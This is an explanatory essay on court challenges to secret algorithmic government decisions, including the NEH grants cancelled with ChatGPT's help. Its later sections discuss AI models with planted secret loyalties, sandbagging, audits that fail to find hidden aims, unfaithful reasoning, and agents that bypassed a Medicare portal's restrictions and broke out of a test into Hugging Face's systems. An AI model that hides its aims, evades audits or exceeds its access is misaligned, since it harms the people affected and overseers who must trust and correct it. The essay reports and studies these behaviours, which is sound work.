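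Houston's school district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The software company SAS kept the method secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores. Teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were correct. He observed that the district could stop using the secret method to dismiss teachers without the company having to reveal its trade secrets. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

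The difference seems to be how much the decision depended on the score. A low score could cost a Houston teacher her job, while Loomis's judge said he had other grounds for the sentence. Officials can therefore easily protect a secret system by saying they considered its output along with everything else. Even an official who approves whatever the model recommends can say this. If courts accept such statements without asking how often the official disagreed with the model, they will mostly protect the officials who exercise the least judgement.

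The judges in the SyRI case took secrecy more seriously. The Dutch government refused to disclose its risk models because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not verify the government's claims about how the system worked, and held this against the government. The judges accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. But they found the system "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in the words of the court's own summary on Rechtspraak, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

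### When the government claims a state secret

Governments can resist disclosure much more firmly when they cite national security. The American state secrets privilege comes mainly from United States v. Reynolds (1953). Three civilians had died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that its release would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, a daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and hardly mentioned the secret equipment. Courts declined to reopen the case, partly because details that look harmless now might have been sensitive then.

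Standing can end a case even earlier. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They argued that their work with people abroad made it very likely that the government would intercept their communications too, and that they were already paying for flights to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that the harm had to be "certainly impending", and that they couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they feared.

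The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants would learn of such surveillance if prosecutors used it against them, so somebody would be able to sue. The Court relied on that assurance, but prosecutors weren't telling defendants, and the Court had no way to discover this from the case in front of it. The Justice Department changed its practice later that year, after Snowden's leaks had drawn attention to the law.

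A claimant with good evidence can still lose because of the state secrets privilege. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, had enough evidence of NSA surveillance for its claim of standing to go forward. The court ended the case anyway, because the government couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets. A person who suspected that an intelligence agency's AI had put her on a list would also have to show standing and overcome the privilege, probably with much less evidence than Wikimedia had.

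Other democracies have softened these rules. In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let a Russian editor challenge a secret phone-interception system without proving that his own calls had been intercepted, because Russian law gave him no effective way to find out. British judges can hold closed hearings in civil cases, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant but can't discuss the secret evidence with him. Critics reasonably call this unfair to the claimant, but a judge does read the documents, which didn't happen in Reynolds.

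### What a judge can order

A successful claimant may get less than she hoped for, and she may still not know how the system works.

| Case | Result | What the claimants learned about the system |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Court struck down the law behind it | The data and procedure it could use, but not the risk models |
| Loomis | Sentence stood, with warnings for future cases | His answers and scores, but not how the formula weighed them |
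| Houston | Settlement barred dismissals based on unverifiable scores | That the district couldn't check the scores, but not how to recalculate one |
| Dun & Bradstreet | Right to an explanation, with the case sent back to Vienna | No adequate explanation by the time of the EU ruling |
| South African grant | Court declared the checks invalid, and the government appealed | How the checks worked, and that officials accepted the databases were unreliable |

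ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* notes that the SyRI judges refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected. The government did not appeal, and the ruling influenced other agencies. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems and many municipal councils questioned theirs. A court can therefore stop a system without understanding it if the law requires the government to explain it. If the SyRI claimants had needed to prove that the risk models were biased, they would probably have lost.

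The South African claimants, who went to court in July 2023, have won a broader judgment, but it has changed little so far because of the government's appeal (Sowetan, 2026, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*). Twala ordered the government to plan for higher payments and a higher income limit within four months. He then gave it permission to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, while the government estimates that 18.3 million might qualify.

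There is a case for waiting for the appeal. The government estimated that narrowing the definition of income could by itself add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost, and the money would be hard to recover if the appeal succeeded. But later payments can't undo the hunger people suffer in the meantime. The Treasury has also insisted that the social development department hold back its plan for a permanent replacement until the judges rule, so the lawsuit has delayed another possible remedy.

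On appeal, the claimants argued that the database checks had wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that officials had rejected 99% of internal appeals, figures they called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Applicants couldn't submit new evidence in an internal appeal, so people wrongly excluded because of an outdated database had no way to correct the error. The 99% rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that the software was nearly always right. The government has since conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

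### Reasons written by a language model

A court that annuls a decision often just sends it back to the officials who made it. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the US Supreme Court set aside an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because its legal reasoning was wrong. The Commission then reached the same result with different reasoning, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Writing the new justification took the Commission's lawyers real work, but a language model could draft one in minutes.

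A model could also write the reasons the first time. The minister might have it send each of the 3,500 unsuccessful towns a page about its traffic counts and potholes. At half an hour per letter, an official would need 1,750 hours to write them, or about a year of full-time work. She would also have to look at each application, which is one reason courts have treated detailed reasons as a sign that somebody thought about the case. If a model writes the letters, their detail is no longer evidence that anyone did.

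The letter could leave out the real reason even if every fact in it is true and nobody intends to deceive. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a model's explanation of its answer is at best weak evidence of how it got there.

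Judges are reluctant to question the reasons officials give for their decisions. American courts presume that officials acted properly, and since United States v. Morgan (1941) they have rarely allowed anyone to question a senior official about what she was thinking. The best-known recent exception to this reluctance concerned the census. In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said he was adding a citizenship question because the Justice Department wanted the data to protect minority voters. Emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since early 2017, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In June 2019 the Supreme Court found by five votes to four that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back. The administration dropped the question the following month.

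Ross's stated reason was plausible on paper, but the claimants defeated it with emails between people who had needed one another's help. The road scheme would produce few such emails, and the closest substitute is the prompt given to the model. The government might argue that an official's exchanges with a model are private deliberations, which courts often protect so that officials can speak frankly. That could be right for an official testing ideas, but it is much less convincing for an instruction that determines who gets paid, because such an instruction is effectively the rule. The lawsuit over humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT is an early test of how courts will treat such evidence.

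Without the prompt, a claimant would have to show that the reasons don't fit the results. In the road scheme, 100 of the 500 winning towns should have lost. If a judge let a wrongly rejected town compare its application with those of ten winners chosen at random, the town would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that was clearly weaker. The ministry would then have to explain why the weaker town got the money. A judge should also be suspicious of reasons that officials produced after the decision or changed when challenged, and the model's log would show when officials wrote those reasons.

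For this reason, a duty to explain still disciplines officials, even if they no longer write the explanations themselves. Twala quotes an earlier case about water supplies, in which South Africa's Constitutional Court observed that having to defend a policy "shone a bright, cold light" on it. Johannesburg had kept revising the policy during the lawsuit, and the court thought it had improved. In the grant case, the government had called any increase unaffordable and then raised the payment by R20. It never explained where the money came from or how it had chosen the figure, and Twala counted this against the government. A model could have written several confident paragraphs of explanation, but an official would have had to swear to them, and the claimants could have checked them against the budget.

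Detailed reasons also limit what officials can say later. If the ministry tells one town that 9,000 vehicles a day is too few, it can't easily defend paying a similar town that has only 6,000. The 3,500 letters would contain thousands of statements like this, and a claimant who obtained them could use a language model to look for contradictions. A minister with something to hide would be safer sending two vague lines, so the law should require detailed reasons.

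## A court case: grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The closest real case to the road scheme is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, two staff members of DOGE, the cost-cutting team whose engineer wrote the Veterans Affairs contract tool, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. One of them had used ChatGPT to help pick the grants. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful.

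Less was hidden here than in the road minister's case. The grantees learned at once that they had lost their money, and in May 2025 DOGE announced on X that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). Outsiders didn't know who had chosen the grants to cancel, or how.

### One question, 1,162 times

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and before DOGE neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal",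 "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. ACLS (2026), the scholarly federation that gave the case its name, puts the number of descriptions at 1,162. Its list of exhibits also includes an instruction, not mentioned in the opinion, that ChatGPT avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox may have wanted to save space, though it would also have made the answers look less mechanical. Some answers used the phrases anyway.

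Fox never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI and didn't know how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of surviving Roman laws, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

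McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants. This is possible, since language models often tell people what they seem to want to hear. But the wording of the question could explain most of the answers by itself, because almost any project about people or the past relates "at all" to diversity.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT's answers changed the outcomes. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could stay on the list of grants to keep, so a yes meant cancellation. But most grants without a yes were cancelled too. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and had marked 1,057 of them as DEI, so it cancelled about 420 without that label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, which means an unmarked grant had about a 91% chance of being cancelled. ChatGPT seems to have supplied reasons for cancelling grants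 more often than it determined which ones survived, so these decisions were only partly AI-driven.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, held the legal authority over its grants, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons for cancelling them. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, then conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The letter quoted in the opinion cites the president's agenda and mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

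### How the method came out

Outsiders saw the first trace immediately because more than 1,400 grantees received nearly identical letters within three days. The grantees could compare letters, whereas each Robodebt victim had seen only their own debt. Many grantees also belonged to associations that could afford lawyers. ACLS sued on 1 May 2025 with the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association. The Authors Guild and a group of grantees sued on 12 May. Two NEH officials also told grantees by email that DOGE had cancelled their awards, and one added that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

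In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations because she thought the grantees would probably win their free-speech claim. The evidence she had seen by then did not mention ChatGPT, and it was too limited to persuade her that they would probably win their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

The government then produced 27 documents as the complete administrative record. They came only from NEH and didn't show who had selected the grants or by what criteria. In September the judge let the claimants request more evidence, and on 18 December she ruled that the record was incomplete. Her *Order* of 22 December (McMahon, 2025) required the government to search the files of every agency and person involved, including messages on any app, by 16 January, and to make four officials available for questioning under oath by 30 January. She refused in advance to consider any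 extension.

The search turned up about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The government withheld others or blacked out parts of them, and after negotiation the two sides still disagreed about 96. The government argued that officials at NEH, DOGE and the General Services Administration, which formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh, shared a legal interest in carrying out the cancellations lawfully, so their emails deserved the same protection as advice from a lawyer. On 5 February, in another *Opinion and Order*, McMahon (2026) rejected every ground for withholding the documents. No lawyer had taken part in 36 of them, and she pointed out that the government's argument would protect almost any email between agencies. In one of the documents, NEH's leaders had told DOGE that some grants did not receive individual analysis.

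Lawyers questioned Cavanaugh, Fox, McDonald and another senior NEH official, Adam Wolfson, between 23 and 30 January. On 6 March 2026 ACLS and its two partners asked for judgment without a trial and filed 39 exhibits, including the transcripts and the spreadsheets of ChatGPT's answers. The filing made proof of the method public 359 days after Fox's first meeting at the agency. Among the four welfare systems, the shortest detection lag was more than three years, for MiDAS.

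That speed is a fair reason for optimism, but Fox made detection easy. He saved ChatGPT's answers in spreadsheets and admitted under oath that he had used it. The claimants still needed a judge who would doubt the government's assurance that 27 documents were the whole record. McMahon later concluded that the government had misrepresented the record and had not searched for documents in good faith.

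### The deleted messages

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Some of their messages had disappeared, and ACLS and its partners asked the court to penalise the government. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that officials should have kept the messages and that nobody could recover them, but still refused.

McMahon gave two reasons. The claimants had won on other evidence, so they couldn't show that losing the messages had hurt their case. They also hadn't proved that anyone had deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. Without such proof, an American federal court can't presume that lost messages were damaging, even if someone was careless or chose an app that deletes messages.

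Emails, spreadsheets, termination letters and testimony survived. Cavanaugh testified that he had used Signal to send DOGE's leaders short updates, which he had first forwarded from his work email, so copies remained. Fox said that he and his colleagues used it for logistics and did "the real work" by email or on government phones. McDonald had used it mainly to talk to members of the council that advises NEH, who had no part in the cancellations. These accounts are plausible and fit the surviving documents, but they come from the people who lost the messages. The judge accepted that the missing messages might well have supported the claimants' case.

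A more careful official could take some encouragement from this ruling. If he did all his business on Signal, claimants would still have to prove his motive before a court would assume the lost messages were unfavorable to him, and the messages that might reveal that motive would be gone. However, claimants with little other evidence could more easily show that the loss had hurt their case, and a court could then order measures to make up for it.

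### Whether ChatGPT's answers were the government's

The government argued that McDonald made the final decisions and DOGE only advised him. McDonald said the same, but he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't, and his own email contradicted him. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon rejected this too. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the answers word for word into the spreadsheets he used to select grants. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, those classifications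 count as the government's own under the Constitution.

If other courts follow McMahon, officials will find it harder to defend a system by saying, as the judge who sentenced Loomis did, that its output didn't decide the outcome. An official could still prepare that defence by occasionally overruling the model. McMahon's approach also meant that the claimants only had to show what Fox asked ChatGPT, the answers it gave and what DOGE did with them, without explaining how ChatGPT interpreted DEI.

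McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because DOGE had penalised grantees for views it linked to DEI and for their association with the Biden administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's answers had singled out projects about particular races, religions and sexes. For example, Fox agreed that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans was DEI because "it's focused on a singular race". Finally, Congress had never given DOGE authority over NEH grants.

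The judge relied heavily on ChatGPT's answers in both the free-speech and equal-protection rulings. The free-speech claim might have succeeded without them, since the government admitted cancelling grants because of DEI. DOGE would also have lacked authority whatever tool it used. But the compelled evidence as a whole turned the claim about DOGE's authority from doubtful to winning, and the claimants added their equal-protection claim only after seeing it.

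Some of the government's other arguments were stronger. A new administration can change an agency's priorities, and the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to fund some activities and not others. McMahon accepted these points for future grants, within the limits of the law, but these grantees already had their awards. Congress had also specifically told NEH to support work on minority cultures, so DOGE was treating a purpose written into the law as a reason to cancel grants.

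The government's strongest argument may have been that the case was in the wrong court. Claims for more than $10,000 under a federal contract normally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money but has no general power to overturn official decisions. The Supreme Court had sided at least partly with the government in similar grant disputes in two emergency orders in 2025. McMahon held that those orders didn't apply to her case because they involved claims under the general statute on agency procedure, while she was ruling on constitutional claims and on DOGE's lack of authority. Several other district judges had taken a similar view, but the Supreme Court hadn't settled the question when she ruled. This is probably the part of her judgment most open to challenge.

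Her decision on jurisdiction also limited what the grantees could win. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, notify every affected grantee of the ruling, and not spend the money elsewhere on the basis of the cancellations. She did not order it to pay anyone. Grantees who want a court to enforce payment may have to bring a second case in the Court of Federal Claims.

The ruling came too late for many grant holders to save their projects as planned. The grant periods of at least five of the seven individual claimants had already ended. Elizabeth Kadetsky had a $60,000 grant to write a book about the theft of antiquities from a temple. The grant would have run until 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

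### Changing one fact at a time

Classifying the programme would have been the most likely way to keep the whole practice hidden. Suppose Fox had asked the same question about an intelligence agency's secret research contracts. The contractors would have known they had lost the work, but they couldn't lawfully have discussed the cancellations in public, and nobody could have posted the exhibits online. The government would probably have answered the December order by claiming state secrets. Judges defer to that claim far more than McMahon deferred to the claim of legal advice, so the case might have ended before any outsider saw the question put to ChatGPT. An inspector general with a security clearance could still have found the spreadsheets, but only by choosing to investigate.

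If the claimants had had no money, the public would still have known about the cancellations but probably not about the use of ChatGPT. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, lost the last $10,000 of his grant. A lawsuit costing, say, $1 million would have cost him 100 times what he had lost. The associations made it possible to share that cost among 1,400 grantees, at about $700 each. Without them, a reporter could have asked for records, but the government maintained that the Freedom of Information Act didn't apply to DOGE, and even in court it first handed over only 27 uninformative documents. A law firm might have taken the case for free or in the hope of recovering its fees, so a lack of money would have been less reliable than government secrecy at keeping ChatGPT's role hidden.

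If Fox had saved neither his prompts nor the answers, the grantees would probably still have won with the search terms, McDonald's email and the government's admission that it had cancelled grants because of DEI. Evidence of ChatGPT's role would have depended on what Fox remembered and was willing to say under oath, since McDonald knew nothing about it. OpenAI might have kept a log, but lawyers seldom demand records from a company unless they suspect that someone used its product. The court could therefore have stopped the cancellations without learning about the AI. That would have made little difference to the grantees, but it would matter a great deal in the road scheme, where the prompt is the best evidence of the minister's purpose.

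Without letters, grantees would still have found out about the cancellations, but later, when the promised money failed to arrive. Katalin Balog, a philosopher who was partway through her grant, would have noticed fairly soon. Nicole Jenkins, whose grant was due to start in August 2025, might not have noticed for months.

But DOGE could have avoided complaints about missing payments by using ChatGPT on new applications instead. Like the towns in the road scheme, rejected applicants would have had little reason to compare their cases or sue. If Fox had asked ChatGPT his question about 1,162 applications rather than existing grants, people outside DOGE might still not have seen the spreadsheet of answers.

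## Purposes hidden inside the AI system

Fox's question to ChatGPT remained in a spreadsheet, and the road minister's prompt would expose her just as surely. But suppose the minister is honest. She gives the model only the published criteria, keeps every log, and shares the whole file with anyone who asks. She doesn't know that someone at the supplier has trained the model to favour towns that use a friend's construction company. Officials, reporters and judges could read every document the ministry holds and find nothing wrong, because the improper purpose is in the model.

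A model like this has a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), as summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sorts such loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how freely the model chooses what to do. They range from a model doing one prearranged thing on one signal to a model deciding for itself when and how to help, as a human spy would. The loyalties that researchers have planted so far are fairly narrow.

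Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This appears to be Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that it was looking up Musk's opinions. xAI changed the model's instructions and said it had not intended the behavior, so this may not have been a secret loyalty in the strict sense. Users spotted the behavior within days because Grok displayed its searches.

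### Who could plant a loyalty, and how it could spread

In an April 2025 Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that a secret loyalty would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also arrange one. They thought it would be very difficult at the time to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing. It took a lot of technical work, and models could manage only basic deceptions that were easy to discover. Every engineer who helped would also have been a potential witness.

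They expect this to change if AI takes over the development of AI. An executive with sole control of an automated research staff could have it plant the loyalty without telling any employees. He could then order the loyal models to build the same loyalty into their successors, until one of those was running a ministry or an army's drones. If the army tested the system only before buying it, that might be too late, because the company's earlier models could already have put great effort into preparing the new one to pass. A loyal model could also underperform on purpose so that outsiders underestimated its abilities.

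Researchers have trained models to conceal an aim, but only this first step in the argument has experimental support, and the rest is a forecast. No company is known to have given one executive sole control of an automated research staff, and no one has publicly demonstrated a loyalty passing undetected through several generations of leading models. At each generation, the loyalty could also fade or the staff could notice it. If it had a 90% chance of passing to each new generation undetected, it would have a 59% chance of passing through five in a row.

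The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is mildly reassuring, although a model that served one executive might have no reason to sabotage anything until that executive asked it to.

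Forethought accepts that both detection and concealment will improve. It says auditors might still fail because their own AI could be much weaker than the company's, or because the company might not let them see enough of the model's internals and training data. Legislators can't do much about the gap in AI capability, but they could require companies to give auditors access.

Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for armies, would limit the reach of any one planted loyalty, but perhaps not enough. The road scheme needs only one model, and in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

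### Experiments on finding hidden aims

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about this aim, to look for anything worrying. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

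The experiment is good evidence that skilled people can uncover a hidden aim, but weaker evidence that access determined which teams succeeded. Even if access had not mattered, there would have been a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the one without it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, on 56 models, which they made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four different ways. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them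 described the planted behaviour.

Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. This can bring out things that conversation does not. Success varied widely by behaviour. By chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and protected the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and on the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

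Tools for reading a model's internals did worse than the best query tools, which complicates the lesson from the 2025 experiment. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, one internal tool raised the agent's success from 1 attempt in 16 to 8, but two query tools raised it to 15. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. With the best query tool for that case, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. However, most of the query tools need more control over the model's input than a public chat window allows, so outsiders still need the developer's or operator's cooperation to use them.

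The agent also failed to understand some of the evidence it obtained. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems, and an internal tool pointed to features connected with programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed the cheating. Meeting the second condition therefore requires an investigator who can interpret the trace as well as obtain it.

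These figures could be too low or too high. A more capable investigator would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think they could have got more out of the tools. But ten guesses is generous, and behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop throughout a model's training.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied models that secretly favoured a particular politician. A fixed set of query techniques never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served, but checking the training data did reveal planted examples.

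### A court expert with only a keyboard

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the road model has a hidden aim, and appoints an expert who can only chat with it. If such an audit finds 35.5% of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 6.7%. With the best tool in the 2026 experiment, the chance would fall to 4.5%. The judge should therefore hesitate to treat either result as clearing the model.

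Repeating the audit would help only to a limited extent, because some hidden aims are harder to find than others, and an expert who has missed a hard one four times will probably miss it again. Five attempts would miss an aim only 11% of the time if they were independent, but they aren't, so the actual rate would be higher. If the aim rarely affects the system's output, the expert may also need tens of thousands of queries to see any sign of it.

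A confession wouldn't be conclusive evidence either. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models' internals to increase honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have. An expert who got the road model to output a statement that it worked for a construction company would still have to show that the company's presence changed the rankings.

A secret loyalty is easier to detect if the reporter knows which company to suspect. Kwon and colleagues think this helps defenders, since the loyalty has to benefit someone in particular. Without access to the model, she could compare the 500 winning towns with public contracting records and see that the friend's customers did suspiciously well. If the ministry then agreed to rescore some applications with only the contractor's name changed, a loyalty that affected most decisions would probably show up, but one that operated only in unusual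 circumstances might not.

At first, though, the public would wrongly suspect the minister, because the friend's customers won. The log would show that she had not cheated, and an inquiry set up to settle only that question could truthfully report this and end there. Investigators would have to ask the less obvious question of whether the ministry had bought a corrupt model.

A court might be able to cancel the awards before anyone answered that question. The towns couldn't easily prove an improper purpose, because no official had one. But McMahon held in the grants case that an AI system's classifications become the government's own when officials adopt them. If other judges agreed, the towns could argue that the ministry had relied on an irrelevant factor, whoever put it there. To find out who did, the court would need the supplier's training records. The supplier would probably claim trade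 secrets, but the judge could let an expert inspect the records in private. The judge should also quickly order the supplier to keep a copy of the exact model the ministry used, because developers replace their models often and an expert can learn little about a deleted model by testing its successor.

### Who noticed two break-ins

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some evidence about who notices when an AI system acts outside its authority. Nobody is known to have planted an aim in either case. OpenAI's agents went further than the company intended while carrying out internal tasks.

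In the first, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. When an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused the agent some information, the agent got around the restrictions and opened non-public files. These included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The article also reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that ministers called the impact minor.

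TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's side from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opened the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovered the breach | 54 |
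| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office found out | 93 |
| 24 September | The Australian public found out | 98 |

The breach happened on 19 June Australian time, so each lag is a day shorter by local dates. The government was told after 84 days, but the detection lag, which runs until public proof, was 98 days. Both are short compared with the lags in the older secrets and the welfare scandals.

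Only OpenAI detected the breach, while reviewing billions of past runs by its agents. It had begun that review because of the other, much more conspicuous incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. A parliamentary committee later questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

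OpenAI therefore had the evidence and a reason to keep quiet. It did tell Australia, but only 30 days after finding out. If one of its executives had secretly wanted the files, he might have had a say in whether anyone sent the email. The company now spends more than $500,000 a day using its own AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. People would struggle to search that much data by hand, but if the models doing the searching shared a secret loyalty with the models under review, they might leave out the incidents that mattered.

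The Australian government wasn't eager for publicity either. On 18 September, after Services Australia had taken the portal offline, its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have wanted time to finish checking the logs, and the government announced the breach six days later. The public learned of his message in November, when the minister tabled the documents at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. Australia is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. The law would mainly help with incidents that a company already knows about and expects somebody to discover.

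The other incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This time the victim noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

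METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the incident with another research organisation, Redwood Research, and published its findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Even with such a full record, the agents' purpose was open to interpretation. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes them as trying to cheat on the test, while METR thought they mainly seemed to want to understand how the test was scored.

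Hugging Face could detect the attack without OpenAI's help because it could see an intruder in its systems. A ministry using a secretly loyal model would see no intruder, since the model has permission to be there. To learn why the model ranked the towns as it did, the ministry would need something like METR's investigation, which depended on OpenAI sharing its records.

### Letting evaluators in

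AI companies have begun to give a few outsiders that kind of access permanently. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, which would make the redacted fact what Pozen calls a shallow secret, since the public would know that something was withheld.

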